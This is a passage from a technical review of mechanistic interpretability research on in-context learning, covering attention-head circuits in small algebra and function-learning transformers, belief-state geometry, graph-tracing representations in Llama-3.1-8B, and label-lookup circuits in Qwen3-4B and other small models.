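For verbatim copying, head 6 in the last layer (head 3.6, counting layers from 0) had an average effect of 0.91, and no other head exceeded 0.08. Head 3.6 was also the only strong head for copying with the order swapped, with an effect of 0.48. It attends to the answer of the matching fact and raises that letter's logit.

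The head promotes the letter it attends to most, even when that letter is wrong. On prompts from dihedral groups that contained the reversed fact, the letter it promoted most was the one it attended to most 97% of the time, but was correct only 32.5% of the time. For the network to answer the other questions correctly, something else has to outweigh this head's output.

Identity recognition combines two effects. For "fn =", head 3.1 promotes both f and n, while head 3.6 attends to earlier facts that reveal the identity and suppresses f. The output of the last attention layer also separates identity questions from others along a single direction. When the researchers pushed 5,000 ordinary questions along this direction, the network answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time, and gave both nearly equal logits. When they also replaced one fact in the prompt with a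 false one implying that the left letter was the identity, the network chose the right letter 96.1% of the time. A false fact about the right letter made it choose the left one 79.6% of the time. Pushing in the opposite direction cancelled the effect of a false fact and restored the correct answer in 97% of cases.

For elimination, Todd and colleagues searched for two 16-dimensional subspaces of the same layer's output, one holding the candidate letters and the other holding the letters ruled out. They took the candidates from one prompt and the ruled-out letters from another, and predicted that the network would choose the remaining candidate. It did more than 99% of the time. Two heads supply some of the ruled-out letters. Head 3.2 attends mostly to the answers of facts with the same left letter as the question, and head 3.4 attends mostly to the answers of facts with the same right letter.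 Both heads suppress the letters they attend to.

When identity questions were included, the subspace for ruled-out letters worked only about 75% of the time, and nearly all the failures involved an identity fact. This is good evidence that identity recognition is a separate mechanism from elimination.

Every head in this account is in the last of the four layers. Head 3.6 can find a matching fact only if earlier layers have already combined that fact's letters, and the account does not explain how they do so. The candidate set is also hard to locate before the last layer. A subspace at the input to that layer's attention controlled the set only about 70% of the time.

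### How much the mechanisms leave unexplained

Todd and colleagues wrote a short program for each method and ran the programs in a fixed order on 2,000 sequences, giving each program only the questions that the previous ones had not solved. They averaged the results over sequences of different lengths.

| | Ordinary questions | Questions that rule out copying |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9% | – |
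| Copying with the order swapped | 12.1% | – |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Elimination | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All programs | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| The network | 92.4% | 87.3% |

The gaps of 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points understate how much remains unexplained, because the totals give full credit for associativity, which the network handles unreliably and for which the researchers tested no internal mechanism. Without associativity, identity recognition and elimination cover 67.8% of the questions that can't be answered by copying. That leaves 19.5 percentage points, more than a fifth of the network's success on these questions, without a mechanism that the interventions support.

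Coverage also measures only which questions a method could solve, not whether the network used it. But the elimination program counts a question as solved only if exactly one letter remains, and a network that narrowed the choice to two letters and guessed would still be right half the time. The unexplained successes on these questions come mainly from sequences with few facts, where elimination should often leave more than one letter, so some of them may come from partial elimination instead of an unknown mechanism.

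Equally accurate networks may use different mixtures of methods. A four-layer and an eight-layer version both scored 99.4% on questions that ruled out copying, but on the associativity prompts the four-layer version scored 85.9% and the eight-layer version scored 51.6%.

### Three circuits in turn

*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler kind of rule and followed how the network's solution changed during training. Each of three tasks is a table that assigns one of 32 labels to each of 64 kinds of item. A prompt shows four items with their labels under one task, followed by a new item to label. The correct pair isn't in the prompt, so the network cannot copy it. The network can store the three tables in its weights, but it has to infer which one applies.

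The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP that output the label. At first both layers attended only to the new item and not to the examples, and accuracy levelled off at 30–40%, about what guessing among three tasks would give. Then the first layer began to attend to the labels in the examples, but not to the items themselves, and accuracy rose to about 75%. Finally the first layer combined each item with its label, the second layer attended to the combinations, and accuracy reached 100%.

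It is perhaps surprising that labels help without their items. Minegishi and colleagues explained this for a version with two tasks, in which each task gives every item a different label. The new item then has two possible labels. If one of them already belongs to another item in the prompt, the answer must be the other. With *K* kinds of item and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(*K* − 1), and otherwise the network has to guess:

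$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{2}{K-1}$$

The formula gives 79% for eight kinds of item and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to this circuit matched it closely. The formula also helps explain why networks trained on 128 or 256 kinds of item skipped this stage in the three-task version, since labels alone would hardly have helped them.

As a causal test, the researchers trained new networks, each restricted to the attention patterns of one stage. Each network levelled off at that stage's accuracy, except the one with the final patterns, which reached 100% without an earlier plateau. Because the restriction applied from the start of training, the experiment shows what a network with those patterns can learn. It is weaker evidence that the original network depended on them, since testing that would require ablating them after training.

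The attention patterns also don't show the central step, which is how the network works out which of the three tables fits the example pairs and looks up the new item's label in that table. They show only that the network gathers the pairs. The MLP might do much of the rest. With two heads, the accuracy curve became smooth, and one head continued to ignore the examples while the other developed the full circuit. The MLP received both heads' outputs, and a complete account would have to explain how it used them.

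### A circuit for applying new functions

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) claim an end-to-end interpretation of a small transformer that learns functions from its prompt. The prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, give the example "B S D = pink blue pink", and end with the question "A S B". The function S puts its second argument on both sides of its first, so the answer is "blue red blue".

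The network has an encoder, which reads the whole prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Each has two layers with eight heads per layer. After training on 10,000 prompts, it answered 94% of 2,000 new ones correctly. According to Tang and colleagues, it works with positions:

1. In the function's example, "pink" records that it came from D, the third symbol in "B S D", and "blue" that it came from B, the first. The output pattern becomes third, first, third.
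2. In the colour definitions, "red" records that A is first in the question, and "blue" that B is third.
3. The decoder goes through the pattern one position at a time and outputs the colour with the matching position, which gives blue, red, blue.

This resembles the field labels in the hand-built program of Smolensky and colleagues, because the rule applies to places rather than particular words. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on internal vectors, identified the function no better than chance anywhere in the network. The network apparently doesn't summarise S in a separate vector.

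The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the head that supplies the output colour. They ablated the heads feeding into it, either one at a time or all but one, and checked where the output head attended and whether its inputs still encoded position. In the most direct test, they swapped the position information of A and B on the path from the question. The output head's attention moved from red to blue, as they predicted, while a random shuffle had no such systematic effect.

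The final answers changed much less. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, so most answers remained correct even though the swap should have made them wrong. Two other decoder heads also supply output colours, and removing any single head hardly reduced accuracy. Tang and colleagues deliberately looked for a minimal sufficient circuit, so they left out redundant heads. Because it lacks those heads, the circuit would probably fail the completeness test of Wang and colleagues.

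The account also excludes every MLP, because earlier work by Wang and colleagues had found MLPs less relevant to tasks of this sort. That isn't a strong reason, since the model in that work could not do its task without its later MLPs. Here, the network might plausibly need an MLP to compare D's position in the whole prompt with that of S. The paper hypothesizes that the network uses this comparison to find that D is third.

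The algorithm seems to arise in more than one network. A larger version, with functions of up to five arguments, reached 96% accuracy and had the same kinds of heads, with two of them merged into one. But the rule is narrow, and performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the function symbol to the front, as in "S A B".

### When each mechanism is used

The researchers chose the order in which the algebra programs run, with verbatim copying first. Some evidence suggests that the network has a similar priority, since head 3.6 attends to an exact match when the prompt also contains the reversed fact. But when the researchers added a false duplicate, so that the prompt contained both "kc = f" and "kc = j", the head attended to both answers and promoted both letters, and the outcome depended on their relative strength.

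Similar conflicts can arise between mechanisms. Suppose the network must predict *xy* in a dihedral group where *xy* = *w* but *yx* = *z*, and the prompt contains *yx* = *z* but not *xy* = *w*. Head 3.6 promotes *z* by copying it. If the prompt also contains *xu* = *z*, head 3.2 suppresses *z*, because *x* cannot give the same result with two different letters. If copying adds 4 to the logit of *z* and elimination subtracts 3, then, other things being equal, *z* ends up 1 above *w* and the network answers incorrectly. If elimination subtracts 5, the network correctly answers *w*. Both mechanisms are active in both cases, so to predict the answer we need to know their strengths as well as which ones are active.

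The mechanism a network uses can also depend on its training data and how long it has trained. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers to infer from one example whether a three-token pattern was ABA or ABB, and to complete a new pattern in the same way. To test for an abstract representation of the rule, they replaced the average vector for one role with that for the other and counted how often the answer switched to the opposite rule. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the swap worked 5% of the time in networks trained on two rules and 95% of the time in networks trained on ten, although both groups had just reached 95% accuracy when tested. After much longer training on two rules, the swap worked far more often, which suggests that a symbolic mechanism had replaced an earlier shortcut.

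Each production in the hand-built program has a condition that determines when it applies. A comparable account of the algebra network would have to predict from the prompt how much each head raises or lowers each letter's logit. Prompts on which copying and elimination favour different letters would be a good test, because merely listing both mechanisms doesn't predict which letter the network will favour.

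## What activation geometry shows about inferred structure

The algebra and function-learning studies searched trained networks for the components that produce a behaviour. Researchers who know the data source can also work out what an ideal observer must track, whatever algorithm it uses, and look for those quantities in the activations.

### The belief an ideal observer needs

A hidden Markov model has a set of hidden states and one matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ for each token *x*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the model, when in state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*. Someone who knows these matrices but can't see the current state can write their belief state as a row vector η with one probability per state. After each token, they multiply η by that token's matrix and rescale the result to sum to 1:

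$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to token *x* beforehand.

Mess3, a process that several of these studies use, has three states and three tokens, 0, 1 and 2. In one version, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. The belief about the current state starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a 0 changes it to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A second 0 then changes it to about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a 1 changes it to about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

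Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences gives the belief-state geometry of the process, which for Mess3 is a fractal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to predict the ideal belief from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. The predicted points reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to only 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from arbitrary activations.

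This is less surprising than the picture makes it look. In the version of Mess3 above, the probability that the next token is 0 equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the probability of the first state, and the other tokens follow the same pattern. The three next-token probabilities therefore determine the belief, and a network that predicts well must contain that information in some form.

Shai and colleagues' second process is a harder test. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An ideal observer who knows that the last token was the first bit of a group has to remember it to predict the third bit, even though the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless. The process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues could recover these states from all the layers together, but not from the final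 layer alone. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. According to the theory, the final layer can lose the distinctions between states because by then the network needs only the next-token probabilities.

This kind of regression finds information whether or not later layers use it, and it doesn't show how the network computed that information. Both processes were also fixed throughout training, so the network only had to infer the current state.

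### Updating beliefs in parallel

The exact update is recursive, because the belief after ten tokens depends on the belief after nine. An attention layer processes all positions at once, so it cannot use its own output at one position to compute the next. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer handles Mess3 despite this constraint. After attention, the model's residual stream contained a fractal different from the belief-state geometry, which appeared only after the MLP.

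To explain the intermediate fractal, they asked what belief an observer could form if every earlier token had to contribute independently. The result is a constrained belief:

$$r_d=\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\Big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\Big]$$

Here *S₍d₎* is the hidden state at position *d* and *z₍s₎* is the token at position *s*. Each bracket is the correction an observer would make after seeing only that token. An attention head can compute this sum because it adds value vectors from earlier positions.

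In Mess3, the correction for a current token of 0 shifts the belief by (0.27, −0.13, −0.13). For each step further back the token is, its correction is multiplied by 0.55, an eigenvalue of the overall transition matrix, because the influence of past states gradually fades. After two 0s the constrained belief is about (0.75, 0.13, 0.13), close to the exact answer. On longer runs of 0s, the probability of the first state approaches 0.93 under the constrained update but 0.82 under the exact one. If each state emitted its own token with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, the constrained update would give the first state a value that reaches 1.59, which is not a valid probability. Piotrowski and colleagues report a close match to trained networks when this emission probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, with growing deviations outside that range.

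The account also predicts what the attention head should look like inside:

- Attention to earlier tokens should fall by the factor 0.55 with each step, whatever the tokens are.
- Value vectors for the same token should be parallel and point towards that token's corner of the triangle.
- Where attention to a position is stronger, the value vector there should be shorter, so that the product stays right.

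The trained network had all three properties. Its first token received unusually strong attention and had a correspondingly short value vector. This relation between attention and vector length is a stronger test of the formula than the exponential decay, which is not an independent prediction because Piotrowski and colleagues had seen it before they derived the formula.

The most persuasive prediction concerns processes that switch states so often that the eigenvalue is negative. With an eigenvalue of −0.5, the corrections should have weights of 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on, but attention weights cannot be negative. A single head should therefore fail, while two heads with opposite value vectors could succeed if one handled the positive terms and the other the negative terms. On such data, one-head networks recovered the geometry poorly, and two-head networks learned this division.

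Two parts of the computation remain unexplained. The input vectors at the first two positions pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why. They also describe the MLP only as a smooth warping that turns the constrained belief into the exact one, and they give no formula for it. The MLP acts on one position at a time, so it can do this only if sequences with different exact beliefs also have different constrained beliefs. The separation they observed between regions of the fractal is consistent with that.

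### Counting evidence for a common cause

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, extend the explanation to the network's output and test it by intervention. Each group in their data has three tokens in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. The cause is + or − with equal probability, and each effect matches it with probability *p*. Each of the three contexts has its own tokens and its own value of *p* (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). When the cause comes last, the network has to infer it from the effects.

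With *p* = 0.8, one effect gives log-odds of ln 4, about 1.39, in favour of the matching cause. Two effects that agree give 2.77, a probability of 0.94, and two that disagree cancel out. In one context, the network never trained on predicting the cause after both effects, so it would have to apply what it had learned about adding evidence in the other two contexts.

Each of the 45 trained networks had 4,051 parameters and only one useful attention head, which roughly averaged the two tokens. When two effects agree, their average points in the same direction as a single effect and has no greater magnitude, so the residual stream at this stage contains the direction of the evidence but not its amount.

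Layer normalisation raises the log-odds when two effects agree. Each token's vector has a component for its value, + or −, and a larger one for which of the three variables it represents. The three variable components sum to zero. If they were equally long, they would lie 120 degrees apart, and the average of two would be half the length of either. Averaging two agreeing effects therefore shortens the whole vector but not its value component. The final layer normalisation divides by the vector's overall size, which enlarges the value component and raises the log-odds. Elhage and colleagues left out layer normalisation when they divided logits into contributions, but in these networks it produces most of the increase in log-odds from agreeing effects.

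In the context with the missing training cases, the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the others, and the log-odds after two agreeing effects fell short of double. The networks had generalised the method, but imperfectly. Mohammadpour and Franke trace the shortfall to many small misalignments between components rather than a single fault.

To check that the network uses the value direction as a belief about the cause, they pushed activations along it and watched two predictions at once. Bayes' rule connects them:

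$$2\Pr(\text{effect})-1=(2p-1)\,\big(2\Pr(\text{cause})-1\big)$$

where both probabilities are for the value +. If the push raises the probability of the cause to 0.9 and *p* is 0.8, the probability that the unseen effect is + should rise to 0.74. The two predictions moved together as the rule requires, most accurately in the context with *p* = 0.9. A vector that affected only the prediction of the cause would have failed this test. Some of the pushes were larger than any belief the network forms by itself, so the most relevant part of the result is the range near the natural values.

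### From known sources to unfamiliar ones

All these networks had learned their source during training. Dai and colleagues (2025) instead gave pretrained language models sequences generated by hidden Markov models, which the language models had to infer from the prompt, and found that prediction could come close to the theoretical optimum. This evidence is behavioural, though, and a network might predict many such sequences well by counting which tokens usually follow each short run, without representing any hidden states.

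Graph tracing is the task on which researchers have most closely examined a pretrained model's internals, and they disagree about what they found. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced the task in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a 4 × 4 grid and generated a prompt by walking at random between neighbouring words. The prompt never mentions the grid. They gave the prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and measured the total probability it assigned to the current word's neighbours.

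Park and colleagues also averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the prompt grew, the 16 points formed the grid. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the points formed a ring. When they used the days of the week in a scrambled circular order, the first two directions kept the usual order of the week, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth.

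To measure how well the activations fitted the graph, they used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbouring words:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here *A₍ij₎* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours in the graph and 0 otherwise, and *h₍i₎* is the average activation for word *i*. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganises its representations to match the graph and then uses them to predict. They suggested that this reorganisation is something like a search for the lowest-energy arrangement, and proved that plotting such an arrangement along its two main directions would draw the graph.

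The paper's baseline for simple copying assumes perfect performance on any word that has already occurred in the prompt. With 25 words, this baseline would reach 87% accuracy after 50 tokens, whereas the model improved slowly at first and then faster. This rules out perfect copying after one occurrence, but not a copying mechanism that becomes more reliable with repetition.

### Induction heads and neighbour mixing

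*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes such a mechanism. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so an induction circuit that repeats what followed "apple" earlier will always produce a valid step, without any information about the grid. Arditi ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they behaved like induction heads or previous-token heads on random text, and set the outputs of the top heads to zero.

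| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid still visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | Yes |
| 32 random heads | about 85% | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 60% | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | No |

Without its induction heads, the model kept the grid but lost most of its accuracy, so the geometry alone is not enough for high accuracy. The last row is harder to interpret because removing the previous-token heads both destroys the geometry and disables the induction circuit.

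Arditi attributes the geometry to previous-token heads adding some of the preceding word's vector to the current one. On this walk the preceding word is always a neighbour, so averaged over many visits, each word's vector becomes a mixture of itself and its neighbours. Arditi tested this on 16 random vectors with 4,096 entries each, adding to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round was enough to make the grid appear in the plot.

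Random high-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular, so if each has length 1, the squared distance between any two is about 2. By a rough calculation, mixing lowers the squared distance between two adjacent words in the middle of the grid to 1.5 and raises it between two diagonally opposite words there to 2.25. Mixing also lowers the Dirichlet energy, so a fall in energy is not evidence that the model is searching for a graph.

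Arditi acknowledges that real heads transform the previous word's vector before adding it. The model also does not explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, even though previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt.

### Interventions on the geometry

Even if mixing produces the geometry, the model could still use it. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) tested whether it does by removing a three-dimensional subspace that contained most of the grid pattern. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 89.7%. Removing 32 of the heads Ransome calls copy heads, apparently Arditi's previous-token heads, reduced accuracy to 28%. Removing the subspace as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance.

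So the subspace matters, but its purpose is still unclear. If it consists of information about preceding words, an induction head may need that information to find its match, in which case removing it would damage copying directly. Another of Ransome's results favours Arditi's account of where the geometry comes from. The pattern lay in similar directions from one walk to the next when the words kept their places, but in barely related directions when the same words changed places, as one would expect if the directions depended on each word's neighbours.

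In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that both mechanisms operate together. They alternated stretches of walks on a grid and a ring, and in one version the two graphs used the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each walk, the activations showed both graphs in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that an induction circuit would instead produce one blended pattern. This is plausible, but they did not test it by applying Arditi's mixing step to the combined walk. The fit to the ring also worsened with longer prompts. The normalised energy, for which lower values mean a better match, rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 in long ones.

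They also fitted a curve to the model's accuracy and found that the model needed more context to learn the grid, which has 24 edges, than the ring, which has 16. They interpret this as a bias towards simpler structures that copying would not produce. But a walk on the grid visits corner words half as often as central ones, while a walk on the ring visits every word equally often, so a copying mechanism might also learn the two at different speeds.

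Their causal tests use 200 pairs of prompts, one from each graph, that end on the same word. They took the last position's activation from one prompt, patched it into the other, and measured how far the model's preference moved from one graph's neighbours to the other's. Patching moved the preference by 60% of the full difference at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30. The 99% shift is almost guaranteed, because the model has nearly finished computing its prediction by layer 30 and the patch copies that prediction across.

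To rule out copying, Kowalyshyn and colleagues separately examined neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the prompt receiving the patch. At layer 30, the patch favoured these neighbours too. But the activation came from a 1,400-token prompt, in which the walk would have crossed each of the grid's edges about 58 times on average. An induction circuit could have copied the neighbour there, and the patch would have carried the result over. A better test would omit one edge from both prompts. For example, the walk might never go directly between "apple" and "bird", while the other 23 edges place them side by side. A model that had inferred a grid should then give "bird" some probability after "apple", and an induction circuit should not.

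The steering experiment is better evidence of a representation of the graph as a whole. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged activations over 1,000 grid prompts, subtracted the average over 1,000 ring prompts, and added five times the difference to the model's activations on new ring prompts. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it 2%, and a vector computed with shuffled labels had almost no effect. One direction influenced predictions from many words. If each word kept its place across the prompts, part of the effect could be a general preference for the central words, which grid walks visit most. The vector also had much less effect on predictions of neighbours missing from the prompt, so Kowalyshyn and colleagues still give local copying a large role.

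*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports finer control in the same language model. Moving activations along a curved surface fitted to the word representations shifted the predictions smoothly across the graph, whereas moving them in a straight line made the predictions jump. Steering along a curved surface also worked on a 9 × 9 cylinder, with separate control of position around and along it. These results strongly suggest that the geometry affects the output. They are still compatible with induction, because moving an activation from one word's region to another's could change which word the later heads look up.

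### Whether the model can use the graph for anything else

A model that has inferred a grid should be able to answer other questions about it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The first test put the walk in the user's message and asked for the next word in the reply, so a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer. The geometry formed just as well as when the model continued the walk directly, but the models often failed to name a valid neighbour. An induction head would have the same difficulty, since the token just before the answer is no longer a word from the walk.

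They then followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid was about 40% at best. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt gave every word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Reasoning models from the leading laboratories, which could work through the graph in written steps, did better, though not reliably.

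Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations have little effect outside the walk. They also find that the geometry was weaker when the same words appeared in the examples of the rule. Arditi's account would predict this, because a word in those examples usually no longer comes right after one of its neighbours.

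## Tracing in-context learning circuits in pretrained language models

The graph-tracing experiments began with a pattern in the activations, and researchers then disagreed about which heads produce and use it. Other studies of pretrained models start with the model's answer and trace the information back through the network, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses this approach to study how Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B classify sentences with invented labels.

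One of their prompts contains the lines "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo", along with more examples, and ends with "I would not go back to that place ->". The model answers "bar". The hidden structure is the rule that complaints get "bar" and compliments get "foo", which the model has to infer from the prompt because the labels are arbitrary.

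The main measure in these experiments is the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. It is in nats (natural-log units), so a margin of 2 means that the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the other. Most of the experiments use pairs of prompts that differ only in one sentence or label, and patch activations from one prompt into the other.

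### Storing a class with each label

At the last arrow, the model needs the class of each example sentence and the label that followed it. In Gao and Gao's account, the residual stream at each label token holds both. The label's identity comes mainly from the token itself. About twenty "writer" heads in layers 10–23 attend from the label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class. Later heads use the class as a key to select where to attend, and the label as the value to copy. Induction heads work the same way, except that their key is the preceding token rather than a class.

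Two swaps separate the effects of keys and values. Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt changed Qwen's margin by 7.18 nats, and patching only the label tokens' values in layers 21–29 reproduced 86% of this change. In the eight heads that attend most sharply to matching labels, the values accounted for 2.16 nats, while the keys moved the margin 0.56 nats in the opposite direction. The second swap kept the labels but replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, which lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. In the same eight heads, the keys accounted for 0.55 nats of this drop, while the values raised the margin by 0.10 nats. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the margin depends much more on the sentence's class than on its wording.

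Gao and Gao also patched the label tokens' keys and values in every layer at once, which reproduced the label exchange perfectly. They point out that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. All the other tokens are the same in both prompts, so once the label tokens' keys and values also match, every other position must compute the same thing in both. Only the patches restricted to certain layers, or to keys or values alone, are evidence about the mechanism.

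### Looking up the matching labels

At the last arrow, the model also needs the class of the new sentence. In Qwen, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write much of this class information. Replacing the new sentence with one of the opposite class changed the margin by 1.33 nats, and patching only these two heads' outputs changed it by 0.53 nats, 40% as much. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare the new sentence's class with the keys and copy the labels that match.

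A reader divides its attention among matching labels, other labels, the remaining tokens and the attention sink, a position where a head puts the attention it doesn't use elsewhere. In Qwen the sink is the first token of the prompt. If all matching labels have the same attention score *L*, and all other labels have a score of 0, the softmax formula gives the share of attention on matching labels:

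$$\text{share}=\frac{M e^{L}}{M e^{L}+(N-M)+R}$$

Here *N* is the number of labels in the examples, *M* is the number that match, and *R* covers the remaining tokens and the sink. With *L* = 1 and *R* = 10, a head gives the matching labels 0.50 of its attention when six out of twelve match, but only 0.20 when one out of two matches.

The formula follows from algebra, so it is informative only if the same constants fit a head on different prompts. Gao and Gao fitted the constants on prompts with twelve examples, where the formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 Qwen heads. The same constants predicted attention with a median error of 0.07 on prompts with one example per class. On prompts with eighteen examples, the median error was 0.15, and the formula overestimated attention for nearly every head. One reader head's total attention to matching labels was 0.18 with six labels and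 0.19 with nine, so adding labels mostly divided the same attention among more of them. Gao and Gao don't know why each head's total stays fixed.

### The gate and the brakes

The model gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. Gao and Gao attribute the improvement partly to a gate that opens when some label in the prompt has occurred twice. Sixteen heads in layers 1–9 detect repeated labels, and later heads gather this information at the last arrow, where it lies along a single direction. When they added that direction on prompts without repeated labels, the sink's score relative to the matching labels fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three sharp readers. A random direction of the same length changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

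This part of the account has gaps. Prompts with repeated labels score about +18 along the gate direction, and prompts without them score about −21. Ablating the sixteen detectors lowers the first group's score only to about 0, so roughly half of the signal comes from sources Gao and Gao did not identify. In tests on twenty of the readers, only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer passed through the readers' queries. In SmolLM3, ablating the detectors moved the gate signal in the expected direction but raised the margin by 0.90 nats on prompts where the account predicts a fall or no change.

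Another 24 heads, the "brakes", push against whichever label came last. The readers favour recent labels, and the brakes offset this. Gao and Gao tested both groups on prompts they had not used to choose the heads:

| Heads ablated | Change in margin, Qwen | Change in margin, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |

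Removing the brakes nearly triples Qwen's average margin but leaves the model biased towards the last label. Removing any single reader worsens performance by at most 0.09 nats, so a search for one essential head would have missed the whole group of readers.

Gao and Gao attribute the large number of heads to each head's limited output. No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven. This can't be the whole explanation, because some heads evidently carry information that others lack. Removing seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four reduced that loss only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying them by eight made it worse.

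### From the readers to the answer

To test whether the groups are connected as they propose, Gao and Gao used pairs of prompts in which one example's class was flipped. With rare words as labels, the flip changed Qwen's margin by 1.80 nats. Patching only the outputs of twenty readers at the last arrow changed it by 1.08 nats, or 60% of the full effect. With labels such as "foo" and "bar", patching reproduced 0.54 of the 0.95 nats.

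They then repeated the patch while keeping the inputs to later components at their original values. With the inputs to the last six layers' attention heads fixed, 0.81 of the 1.08 nats remained, so about 0.27 had passed through those heads. Fixing the inputs to those layers' MLPs as well left 0.39, so about 0.42 had passed through the MLPs and the rest went straight to the logits. The MLP route is the largest, but they do not explain what the MLPs do with the readers' output. The route also varies between models. Twenty readers carried the entire flip in SmolLM3 but about half of it in Llama, where fixing the later inputs did not reduce their effect.

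### Adding up the logit

Because every component adds to the residual stream, Gao and Gao can also split the whole margin into contributions from the token's embedding *e*, the heads' outputs *a₍i₎* and the MLPs' outputs *m₍l₎*:

$$\text{margin}=\frac{1}{\rho}\left(w\cdot e+\sum_i w\cdot a_i+\sum_l w\cdot m_l\right)$$

where *w* is the direction that favours the right label over the other and ρ is the scale used in the final normalisation. On each prompt, the sum matched the model's own margin with an average error of 0.045 nats in Qwen.

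Gao and Gao describe this equation as an identity that they use to check their measurements. It would also hold for a transformer with random weights. It shows how much each component added but not why, and it attributes each contribution to the last component that wrote it to the stream. When the new sentence's class changes, attention layers 21–29, which contain most of the readers, directly account for only 0.36 nats of the 1.33-nat change, but patching those layers' outputs accounts for 1.10 nats. Most of their contribution reaches the answer through later components, so the sum attributes it to those components instead.

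A harder test is to keep only the named components and see whether the model still works. Gao and Gao did this at the last arrow, replacing the outputs of all the remaining heads there with their outputs on a different prompt with the same pair of labels. The late MLPs and all earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored classes and labels but not how it stores them. With 79 heads kept, the margin fell from 1.14 to 0.67 nats for rare-word labels and from 0.55 to 0.27 for symbols.

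Gao and Gao later added 110 heads they had found using real words as labels. The resulting 189 heads, about a sixth of the model's total, gave margins higher than the full model's by 1.26 nats for rare words and 0.89 for symbols. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, because leaving out the remaining heads there no longer lowers the margin. The result is poor by Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test, though, because the gap of 0.89 nats for symbols is larger than the gap of 0.69 from keeping no heads. The 189 heads are clearly enough to retrieve the right label, but the omitted heads reduce its margin, so an explanation of the model's actual probabilities would have to include them. Gao and Gao also did not run the full version of Wang and colleagues' minimality test.

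### Building the circuit and training it from scratch

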